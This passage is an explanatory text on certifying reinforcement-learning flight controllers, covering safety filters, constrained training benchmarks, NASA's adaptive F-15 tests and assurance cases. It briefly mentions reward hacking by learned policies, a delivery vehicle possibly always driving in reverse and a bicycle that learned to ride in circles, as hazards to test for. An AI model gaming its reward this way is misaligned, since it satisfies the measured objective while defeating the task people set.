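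False alarms are a separate danger when people are on board. One pilot told the Auto GCAS researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these flights, the developers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Designers could not let the elevator network's monitor wait that long to intervene without first reducing the uncertainty about sensors and actuators.

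### Reliance on the filter

Even when a filter is always on, a policy's dependence on it matters because each intervention is another chance for the filter to fail. In Hamilton and colleagues' explicit Simplex tests, policies trained with the filter but no penalty needed an average of 242 interventions per flight, while those trained with the penalty needed about one. If the filter fails equally often on each intervention, the first group is more than 200 times as likely to have a filter failure on a given flight.

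A team can deal with this by penalising interventions in training, testing the finished policy in simulation with the filter off, and setting a limit on how often the filter may act in service. F3269 likewise advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

When the team retrains the network, the proofs and test results for the monitor and backup remain valid because neither component depends on the network's parameters, and F3269 lists simpler updates among the benefits of this approach. The team would still have to repeat the 300 hours of flying without an intervention, because the original hours are evidence only of the old network's intervention rate.

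## Does constrained training count as evidence, and can training continue in service?

A monitor rarely has to act if the policy has learned to stay well within the limits the monitor enforces. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to train such policies by setting a limit on harm that is separate from the reward. This may make the policy safer, but assessors still have to decide how far the training counts as evidence of safety, and whether that evidence still holds if the policy keeps learning.

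### A reward and a budget

The usual formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ to every step, which is never negative. For the elevator network, the cost might be 1 whenever the angle of attack exceeds 14 degrees and 0 otherwise. The costs of a flight $\tau$ add up to $C(\tau)$, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for their average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$$

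With an ordinary reward, the designer has to guess how many points to subtract for a stall. The *Lagrangian method* finds that number during training. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda$, the price in points of one unit of cost, and repeats three steps:

1. Fly a batch of simulated flights and calculate their average cost $\hat{C}$.
2. Raise the price if the average is over budget and lower it if the average is under, but never below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C} - d))$.
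3. Update the policy with a method such as PPO, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

Suppose training can choose only between the two policies from the earlier example. Before stall penalties, the aggressive policy scores 10 points more per flight than the careful one, but it stalls once in twenty flights. The limit is 0.01 stalls per flight, and the penalty starts at 100 points per stall. The aggressive policy exceeds the limit by 0.04 stalls per flight, so with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ each update raises the penalty by 40 points. After three updates the penalty is 220 points, and the aggressive policy loses an average of 11 points per flight to stalls. This is more than its 10-point advantage, so training switches to the careful policy.

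The careful policy never stalls, so the penalty falls by 10 points per update. When it reaches 190 points, the aggressive policy scores higher again and training switches back to it. After that, the aggressive policy returns for one update in every five. The average over training is exactly 0.01 stalls per flight, but a team that freezes the policy during one of those updates gets one that stalls five times as often as the average.

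Real training moves between behaviours more gradually, but it oscillates for the same reason. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, the multiplier adds up past violations as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors, so it reacts late and overshoots. Some methods add the other two PID terms to damp the oscillation.

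### Why meeting the budget is not a safety claim

Suppose the budget allows an average of one time step per flight beyond the angle-of-attack limit, and the controller runs at fifty steps a second. A policy that holds the aircraft beyond the limit for two seconds in 1% of flights, and never exceeds it in the rest, meets this budget. So does a policy that exceeds the limit for a fiftieth of a second in every flight. The Lagrangian method treats the two alike because it constrains only the average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a budget also does not make any single command safe.

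Setting the budget to one in a billion would not help, because almost every batch of simulated flights would contain no violations from which to adjust the multiplier.

Many formulations also discount future costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a stall ten seconds into the flight counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these methods, defines the constraint on discounted costs but scores finished policies on undiscounted costs, which is the better practice.

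Other constraints look beyond the average. The table applies them to the policy with a cost of 100 in 1% of flights.

| Constraint | Example of a requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average cost is at most 1 | Passes |
| Chance constraint | At most 5% of flights cost more than 1 | Passes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The worst 10% of flights cost at most 1 on average | Fails, with an average of 10 |
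| Hard constraint | No flight incurs any cost | Fails |

A chance constraint is the closest to an aviation target because it limits how often something happens, but it ignores how bad the violation is. CVaR accounts for both. If $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of flights do not exceed, then for the worst share $\alpha$ of flights

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

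In practice, a team flies 100 test flights and averages the ten most costly.

Most people take safety to mean a hard constraint, one the controller never violates. Because costs are never negative, this is equivalent to an expected-cost budget of zero, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO*. With a zero budget, however, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost during training, can only rise. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, the policy may become too conservative to complete its task.

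Some hard limits also require the controller to have memory. If an actuator tolerates a limited number of abrupt reversals per flight, the right command depends on how many have already occurred. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the controller an extra number that tracks how close it is to breaking the limit. Limits that apply separately in each state need a separate multiplier for every state, which a second network has to approximate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard update makes such a network oscillate severely.

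### Benchmark results after training

In Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark, simulated robots must avoid hazards or obey speed limits. The usual cost limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tests five standard methods on a task in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Three use a Lagrange multiplier, and the other two, FOCOPS and CPO, restrict each policy update directly.

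| Method | Return | Average cost (budget 25) | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the budget on average. It did so by doing little of the task, and its worst episodes still reached more than five times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming then tried 16 stricter configurations, some of which used CVaR in training. None brought the worst episodes within budget, and the return fell towards zero as the penalties grew.

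Speed limits were easier to meet. On three of four simulated running tasks, a CVaR-based method kept the worst 10% of episodes within budget in every training run, with a good return. Tetteh and Fleming found that this happened on tasks where many episodes were both safe and productive. An angle-of-attack limit is more like a speed limit than a field of obstacles, so the elevator network may be one of the easier cases. But by the zero-failure rule, 100 test episodes without a violation exclude only violation rates above about 3%.

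Driving produced worse results. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian policies in a driving simulator, on scenarios from the training pool. The policies exceeded the cost budget in 18% to 39% of episodes, depending on traffic and map size. In about four in five of those episodes, the cost was more than four times the budget. In a separate racing simulator, none of the policies finished the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven a shorter distance. A cost figure therefore means little without a measure of how much of the task the policy completed.

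Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian had the best safety record, keeping its average cost within budget in 23 of the 24 cases, but it earned the highest return among the safe policies in only two. P3O earned the highest return among the safe policies in eight cases but stayed within budget in only about 71% of all 24.

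Setting the permitted level of violations to zero during training has not eliminated them either. Wagner and colleagues trained 11 methods this way and counted the episodes without a violation. On one speed-limit task, several methods reached 100%. On the four tasks that involved pushing a block or reaching goals, none exceeded 93%, and the policy that reached 93% had a negative return. Their own method requires each update to achieve 75% of the largest available reduction in constraint violation and leaves the rest of the update free to improve the reward. It completed 66% to 79% of episodes on those four tasks without a violation and earned a positive return. They recommend combining it with safeguards in operation.

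### What the training can contribute

Constrained training can give a team a better candidate to verify. A policy that rarely approaches its limits will probably produce fewer counterexamples in a proof and require fewer interventions by a monitor. Penalizing interventions had that effect in Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments.

Constrained training also leaves a clearer record of what the designers intended. A reviewer can trace a cost of 1 above 14 degrees to a safety requirement much more easily than a penalty of 100 points found by trial and error. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the cost budget from 25 to 15 or 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to the new budget on every task. A very high final multiplier suggests that the limit conflicts with the task.

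A training constraint records the developers' intent, but it does not show that the trained policy fulfils that intent. An assessor should give equal credit to two frozen policies that pass the same independent tests and proofs, even if only one was trained with a constraint.

### Exploring on the real machine

Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, but each one is a hazard on a physical machine, and final scores don't show them. Tomilin and colleagues measured four methods throughout training on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to obey a speed limit. All four ended within the budget for violations, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget.

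Zhang and colleagues found that policies with the standard multiplier exceeded the cost limit for 55% to 81% of training on two tasks. The PID version reduced this to between 45% and 73%, and their own version, which also estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, to between 29% and 71%.

Even perfect compliance with a cost budget could be unacceptable on an aircraft. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines the cost rate as the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps allows a rate of 2.5%. Over a million steps at 50 steps per second, the elevator network could spend more than eight minutes beyond its angle-of-attack limit without exceeding the budget.

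A filter that corrects commands can prevent many of these violations. In simulation, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that filters greatly reduced or eliminated them, and that the policies performed at least as well as those from constrained methods. On hardware, however, the filter needs a trustworthy model of the machine before training begins, and the policy may come to depend on the filter.

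### Why a small retraining has no obvious boundary

Retraining a controller in a simulator avoids the physical danger, but the retrained controller still needs new evidence. Suppose a simple controller computes its command as $u = w \times \text{ReLU}(e)$, where $e$ is the pitch error, $u$ and $e$ are in degrees, and $w = 1$. Pilots find it sluggish at an error of 2 degrees, so the team trains it to command 3 degrees there instead of 2. Training raises $w$ to 1.5, which also raises the command at an error of 8 degrees from 8 degrees to 12.

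A larger network can make more local changes, but its states still share parameters. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, the command in any state $s$ changes by about

$$\Delta u(s) \approx \nabla_\theta u(s)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Retraining a network with smooth activation functions rarely leaves its output exactly the same for any input. Every command may change slightly, and some may change a lot.

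Repeating training with the same settings does not ensure the same safety, either. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests, two sets of policies trained this way differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points in how often they exceeded four times the budget.

A team could create a boundary by proving a limit on how much retraining changes the controller's commands. The difference between the old and new networks is itself a network, so a verifier can bound it. Suppose the two networks' commands never differ by more than half a degree. In the earlier closed-loop example, where each command removes a tenth of its own size from the pitch error, the new version adds at most 0.05 degrees per step to the disturbance. The old proof still holds if it had at least that much margin. This would work best for minor updates. Retraining meant to fix a sluggish response has to change some commands substantially,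 and the team would need a new proof for the flights where those commands occur.

### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006, engineers on NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project let a neural network learn in real time during flight while the flight control system simulated failures, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. They used a modified F-15 with extra control surfaces near the nose.

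This was adaptive control rather than reinforcement learning. The network adjusted itself to reduce the gap between the aircraft's intended and actual response, not to increase a reward, and it added its corrections to those of a conventional controller. NASA planned the tests for a limited range of flight conditions. The team simulated a loss of stability and a stuck tail surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the stuck-surface case in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

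Bosworth reported in a summary for NASA that the network's parameters had moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise had not harmed the learning. The system disengaged for safety only after very aggressive pilot inputs. The simulated loss of stability was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted.

As the network adapted to the stuck tail surface, the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Bosworth noted that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the system's. The pilot was learning the aircraft's new behaviour while the network was changing it, so tests of the network alone could easily have missed the problem.

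Burken, Hanson and colleagues later judged in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the system had shown promise when damage made the aircraft unstable but had brought little or no improvement when a control surface failed. They then developed an improved version. The flights showed that a learning controller can help in the emergencies for which it is most attractive but can introduce a new hazard in a different emergency.

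### Frozen, updated or still learning

Current guidance assumes that policies are frozen. AVSI and Ribeiro and colleagues would both call for new certification of the full-authority elevator network after every retraining, so frequent updates would be expensive.

Controllers are mostly not allowed to keep learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying its framework deliberately prevents adaptive or continuous learning for now. EASA did not mention the subject when it announced Proposed Issue 03. The ISO and IEC scheme for functional safety and the EU's Machinery Regulation also restrict learning in service.

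This caution makes statistical sense because, if a policy changes after every flight, no version has more than one flight of evidence. The team would then have to prove properties of every policy the learning rule could produce, or rely on a monitor and backup that work whatever the policy does.

### What monitoring in service can detect

A frozen policy still needs monitoring because the machine and its surroundings change. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said a traffic-detection system then awaiting certification would be subject to "continuous safety assessment" in service.

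An airline using the elevator network could record how often the inputs leave the declared domain, how far the aircraft's motion differs from the simulator's prediction, and how often the monitor intervenes. It could also apply the cost function from training to real flights and add up the time spent beyond the angle-of-attack limit. A worn actuator might show up in these records long before it caused an accident.

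Such records make changes in common events easy to detect. Suppose an airline flies 100 aircraft for 3,000 hours each per year, and the monitor intervenes once every 100 hours. The airline would expect about 58 interventions a week. If an update or a worn part doubled the rate, it would see about 115 the next week, far more than chance would explain.

Catastrophic failures are too rare for this. If their rate rose from the target of one in a billion per hour to one in a million, the same fleet would still have a 74% chance of flying for a year without such a failure.

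## What does an assurance case for a learned controller contain?

Tests, proofs, monitors and service records each support part of a safety claim, but none is enough on its own for the elevator network. The manufacturer has to explain how they fit together. Engineers call this explanation an assurance case or a safety case. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have long used such cases, and UL 4600 requires one for autonomous vehicles.

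### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the elevator team claims that the angle of attack exceeds 14 degrees in at most one flight in 1,000. Its evidence is 3,000 simulated flights in which the angle never exceeded that limit. That is enough flights under the zero-failure rule, but they support the claim only if the simulator is accurate at high angles of attack, the simulated weather resembles real weather, and the aircraft carries the same network that flew the tests. The argument states each of these conditions as a further claim that needs its own evidence, so an assessor who doubts the simulator can see which conclusions depend on it.

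Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses GSN throughout. The top claim branches into narrower claims until evidence supports each one directly. Other nodes record how the team divided a claim, what it assumed, and the context in which the claim holds, such as the network's operational design domain.

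A tree of claims can have a gap that is easy to miss. If a team argues that the aircraft is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on a list, the conclusion follows only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore want the narrower claims to guarantee the broader one wherever possible. Here, the team would have to add the claim that the list is complete and find evidence for it.

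*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) also recommends separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. For example, the claim that a monitor takes over before the aircraft stalls is about risk, while the claim that qualified engineers tested the monitor is about confidence in the test results. When a case mixes the two, readers can lose track of how the design prevents an accident.

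### From AMLAS to AMLAS-RL

GSN does not specify which claims a team should make about a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) fills that gap for supervised learning with a six-stage method developed at the University of York. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which the team completes with the details of its own system. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted the method for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

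| Stage | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the component must meet | No change |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into requirements for the model, such as an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians | Judge whole sequences of actions, so the requirements largely match those of the system |
| 3. Data management | Specify and collect data for training, testing and verification | Write plans for training, internal testing and verification |
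| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it | Also record the reward function, and choose between candidate policies by the safety requirements |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data it has not seen | Carry out a plan that the developers have not seen, and look beyond the reward |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the whole system and log its errors | Also log the sequence of states that led to each error |

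The third stage changes most. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four requirements to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to give the policy the kind of sensor readings the real machine will produce (relevant), reproduce the machine's motion (accurate) and cover the operating conditions (complete). The training plan has to make the policy visit important states often enough (balanced). The reward also affects which states the policy visits, but the team designs it in the fourth stage, so the two stages overlap. Imrie and colleagues leave that overlap for future work.

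AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, with the explicit assumption that those requirements are right. The case for the whole aircraft or vehicle has to justify that assumption.

### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie in random positions. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. A hazard study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that a collision would endanger the workers who had to recover the vehicle. The scoping stage produced three requirements:

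- reach the destination before the energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6
- spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- collide with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The policy has full control of the vehicle, so the team carried these requirements into the second stage unchanged. The team noted that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions were likely to conflict with reaching the destination, so that the developers could account for the conflict in the reward.

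In the third stage, the developers planned 500 practice missions in Safety-Gymnasium, followed by 1,000 test missions. They let practice missions run for up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy would last, so that the policy could explore more. A separate verification team planned 500 random missions and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also planned to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further missions and use the program PRISM to calculate the probability of each outcome.

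The developers trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, a model-free method. The policy received 48 range-sensor readings and set the speeds of two wheels. They rewarded it for getting closer to the destination and penalized it 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In the developers' own tests, it reached the destination in 60.2% of missions, and they passed it on for verification.

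| Result | Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No mission above 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judged that the policy generally met its requirements but failed the first two when it started near the obstacle. They recommended returning to the third stage to reconsider all three plans. The policy therefore never reached deployment, where they had planned to test it on complete deliveries and look for reward hacking, such as always driving in reverse, which could endanger the goods.

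### Does the evidence support the claims?

The random missions do not establish that the policy meets the required 60% success rate. It succeeded in 304 of 500 missions (60.8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. To show with 95% confidence that it met the target, the policy would have had to succeed in about 64% of the 500 missions. If its true success rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 missions to show this.

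The result near the obstacle is just as uncertain. The policy succeeded in 57.6% of 250 missions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 64%, so the result does not prove that the policy falls short. Sending the policy back was still right, because the developers have to show that it meets the requirement.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, so an average cannot show that it was met. If nine missions in ten spent 6 steps in the zones and the tenth spent 100, the average would be only 15.4. An average above 20 does prove that at least one mission exceeded the limit. The average for the missions near the obstacle therefore disproves the claim, but the average for the random missions neither proves nor disproves it. The verification team could have settled the matter by counting the missions that exceeded the limit.

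The evidence on collisions is stronger. In random missions, the confidence interval for the collision rate stays below 8%. Near the obstacle, it reaches about 12%, so the policy has not met the collision requirement there either. The measured rate there, 7.6%, looks acceptable only if the interval is ignored.

The probabilistic model adds less evidence than readers might assume from its separate column. PRISM's calculation is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities come from simulated missions with the same policy and simulator. The model's states also leave out the distance to the destination, which affects the chance of arriving.

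An assessor should check the documents as well as the statistics. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision adds 10 points. The printed formulas for PRISM also swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so they require a collision probability of at least 0.6. The results make sense only if the programs used the intended versions. The developers' collision rate of 7.56% is odd too, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions. These are probably writing errors, but an assessor can't tell a misprint from a programming error without comparing the documents with the code and the test records.

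The targets are too loose for almost anything but a worked example. Even if each mission lasted an hour, a collision probability of 0.1 per mission would be a thousand times the highest failure rate allowed in PL a, the lowest level for machinery, and 100 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. These figures measure different things, but differences in definition do not explain gaps that large. A team could use the same six stages for a more dangerous machine, but it would need other evidence in the fifth, because even 500 missions without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 0.6% per mission.

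### Other cases for reinforcement learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents an earlier safety argument for controllers that keep learning in service. Four claims support its top claim that the system is acceptably safe: its present configuration is safe, it can change that configuration safely as it learns, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it can't do so, and that state is itself safe. Bragg and Habli gave no evidence for these four claims and listed open problems, including how to choose the reward and when the system should give up control.

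Once an elevator network is frozen, the claim about safe learning no longer applies in flight, and the assurance case depends almost entirely on the claim about the network's present configuration. AMLAS-RL provides a structure for arguing that claim. Bragg and Habli's other claims are still useful, because to support them the team must explain how the aircraft switches from a failing network to a safe backup.

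Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote a safety case for a controller that drives a Quanser QCar, a small research car, through an indoor crossing without traffic lights. Up to three other cars at the crossing may behave cautiously or aggressively. Other researchers had already trained and tested the policy, so Sivakumar applied only the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment. The case omits the data management, learning and verification stages, which contain most of what AMLAS-RL had to change.

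The QCar case requires the policy to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time and to perform as expected in every situation within its domain. The evidence comes from the developers' own paper, which describes four scenarios where all the cars crossed safely. If the developers ran each scenario once, four runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 4% or less at the same confidence would take 74 runs without a collision. The case also cites these results as evidence that its requirements are valid, but a car can meet a requirement that is wrong or incomplete.

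SAFE-RL, presented by Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaces many of the claims in an assurance case with questions. They developed it mainly with small drones in mind. Its 17 questions cover readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and the team using it must give evidence or a justification for each answer. Two of the paper's co-authors and one outside expert tried it on their own projects.

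One question is whether the system can detect situations outside its training. One co-author described a method that measures how far new observations lie from the training data. The other admitted having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some way to detect anomalies. The published table has a tick beside both answers. Such questions can expose a missing safeguard, but someone still has to judge the answers and reject the weak ones.

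### Confirmation bias

Dearstyne and colleagues chose questions instead of claims partly because a case made of positive claims may reinforce its developers' bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the same criticism in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. She argues that people trying to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and that they can always find some, whether or not the system is safe.

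The best-known example is the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that its safety case had declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not", and blamed a culture of "paper safety". But Hawkins points out that the inquiry also found that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that Leveson relies too heavily on this one failure and does not show that safety cases are ineffective.

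Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, concede in *Safety Cases* that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They add that hardly anyone has measured the value of other safety activities either, so the useful comparison is between safety cases and the alternatives. For a learned controller, the main alternative is a fixed list of objectives such as DO-178C. A network can satisfy some of those objectives, including structural coverage, and still move an aircraft's elevator the wrong way.

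Independent review is the usual defence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* All 19 had used some form of review, though one thought engineers relied on it too much. Bloomfield and Rushby consider outside reviewers good protection but note that they are usually involved late and only occasionally. AMLAS-RL involves independent people earlier by having a separate team write a verification plan that the developers can't see. In the vehicle example, that plan exposed the problem near the obstacle, which the developers' 1,000 random missions had not revealed.

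Another defence is to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why the argument could fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence does not support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. An example is the objection that an average does not show what happens on every mission.

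Bloomfield and Rushby offer a test that helps to find undercutting defeaters. They ask how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If $p$ is the probability of the evidence in the first case and $q$ its probability in the second, one common measure of the evidence's strength is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

A value near 1 means strong evidence, and a value near 0 means the evidence hardly matters. The delivery vehicle's 304 successes in 500 missions are only about twice as likely at a true success rate of 62% as at 58%, so the value is about 0.3. Its 27 collisions are over 20,000 times as likely at a true collision rate of 8% as at 12%, so the value is almost 1. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating exact values, because asking how strongly the evidence favors the claim over its opposite is often enough to reveal weak evidence.

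Twelve of the practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study had used defeaters. One reported that the first search for them found about 25 new problems in a product that already had several safety cases, and about a dozen were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the ordinary process had missed a lot. The practitioners also pointed out that nobody knows when to stop looking. A team could make a case look stronger by listing trivial doubts and answering them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater matters, how severe it is and what assumptions it depends on, and explaining any decision to dismiss one.

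### A skeleton case for the elevator policy

The following outline is for an airliner's pitch-control system in which a conventional monitor and backup controller can take over from the frozen network. The top claim is that, within the declared operating conditions, the system causes a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

| Supporting claim | Type of evidence | A defeater to look for |
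|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every way in which pitch control could cause a catastrophe | Safety analysis: functional hazard assessment, and review by pilots and independent engineers | An unlisted hazard, such as rapid elevator reversals that wear out the actuator |
| The simulator is accurate enough for every claim that relies on it | Measurement: component tests, replayed commands, and flights that engineers did not use to adjust the simulator | Too few real flights near the stall |
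| The network needs rescuing at most once in 100 flight hours | Statistical: independent simulated tests, searches for rare failures, and at least 300 flight hours without an intervention | The team chose this network because it passed the same tests |
| The network's commands stay within stated limits | Formal: proved bounds on the network's output | A harmful sequence of commands, each within its limit |
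| When the network needs rescuing, the monitor and backup fail at most once in ten million cases | Runtime assurance: proof that the backup can recover the aircraft, DO-178C evidence at DAL A, and flight tests | A gust or sensor fault that defeats the network and the backup together |
| The aircraft runs the network that the team tested | Software: file comparison, and matching commands on the training and flight computers | Rounding differences that build up during a flight |
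| The evidence stays valid in service | Operational: records of interventions, unusual inputs and actuator wear | A change that the records do not capture |

Multiplying the two rates in the table gives the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided that the second rate holds in the conditions that make the network fail. The top claim also depends on the claim that the requirements are complete, because the multiplication leaves out any catastrophe that the monitor was not designed to prevent.

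The limits on the network's commands support the proof for the backup because they restrict how bad a state the network can create before the monitor acts. To claim credit for these limits, the team has to use the same ones in both proofs. Otherwise, engineers could verify the backup for a network that issues milder commands than the one on the aircraft.

The table omits constrained training because the case is about the finished network. The team would still include the reward, the constraints and the training record as context. Reviewers could use them to search for defeaters, for example by checking whether the reward lacks a needed penalty, as it did when the bicycle learned to ride in circles.

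If the network is retrained, the team has to renew the evidence for the rescue rate, the command limits and the installed version, and check that the new network stays within any limits used in the backup's proof. The team may also need to extend the simulator evidence, because the new network could fly the aircraft into conditions where engineers have never compared the simulator with real flight.
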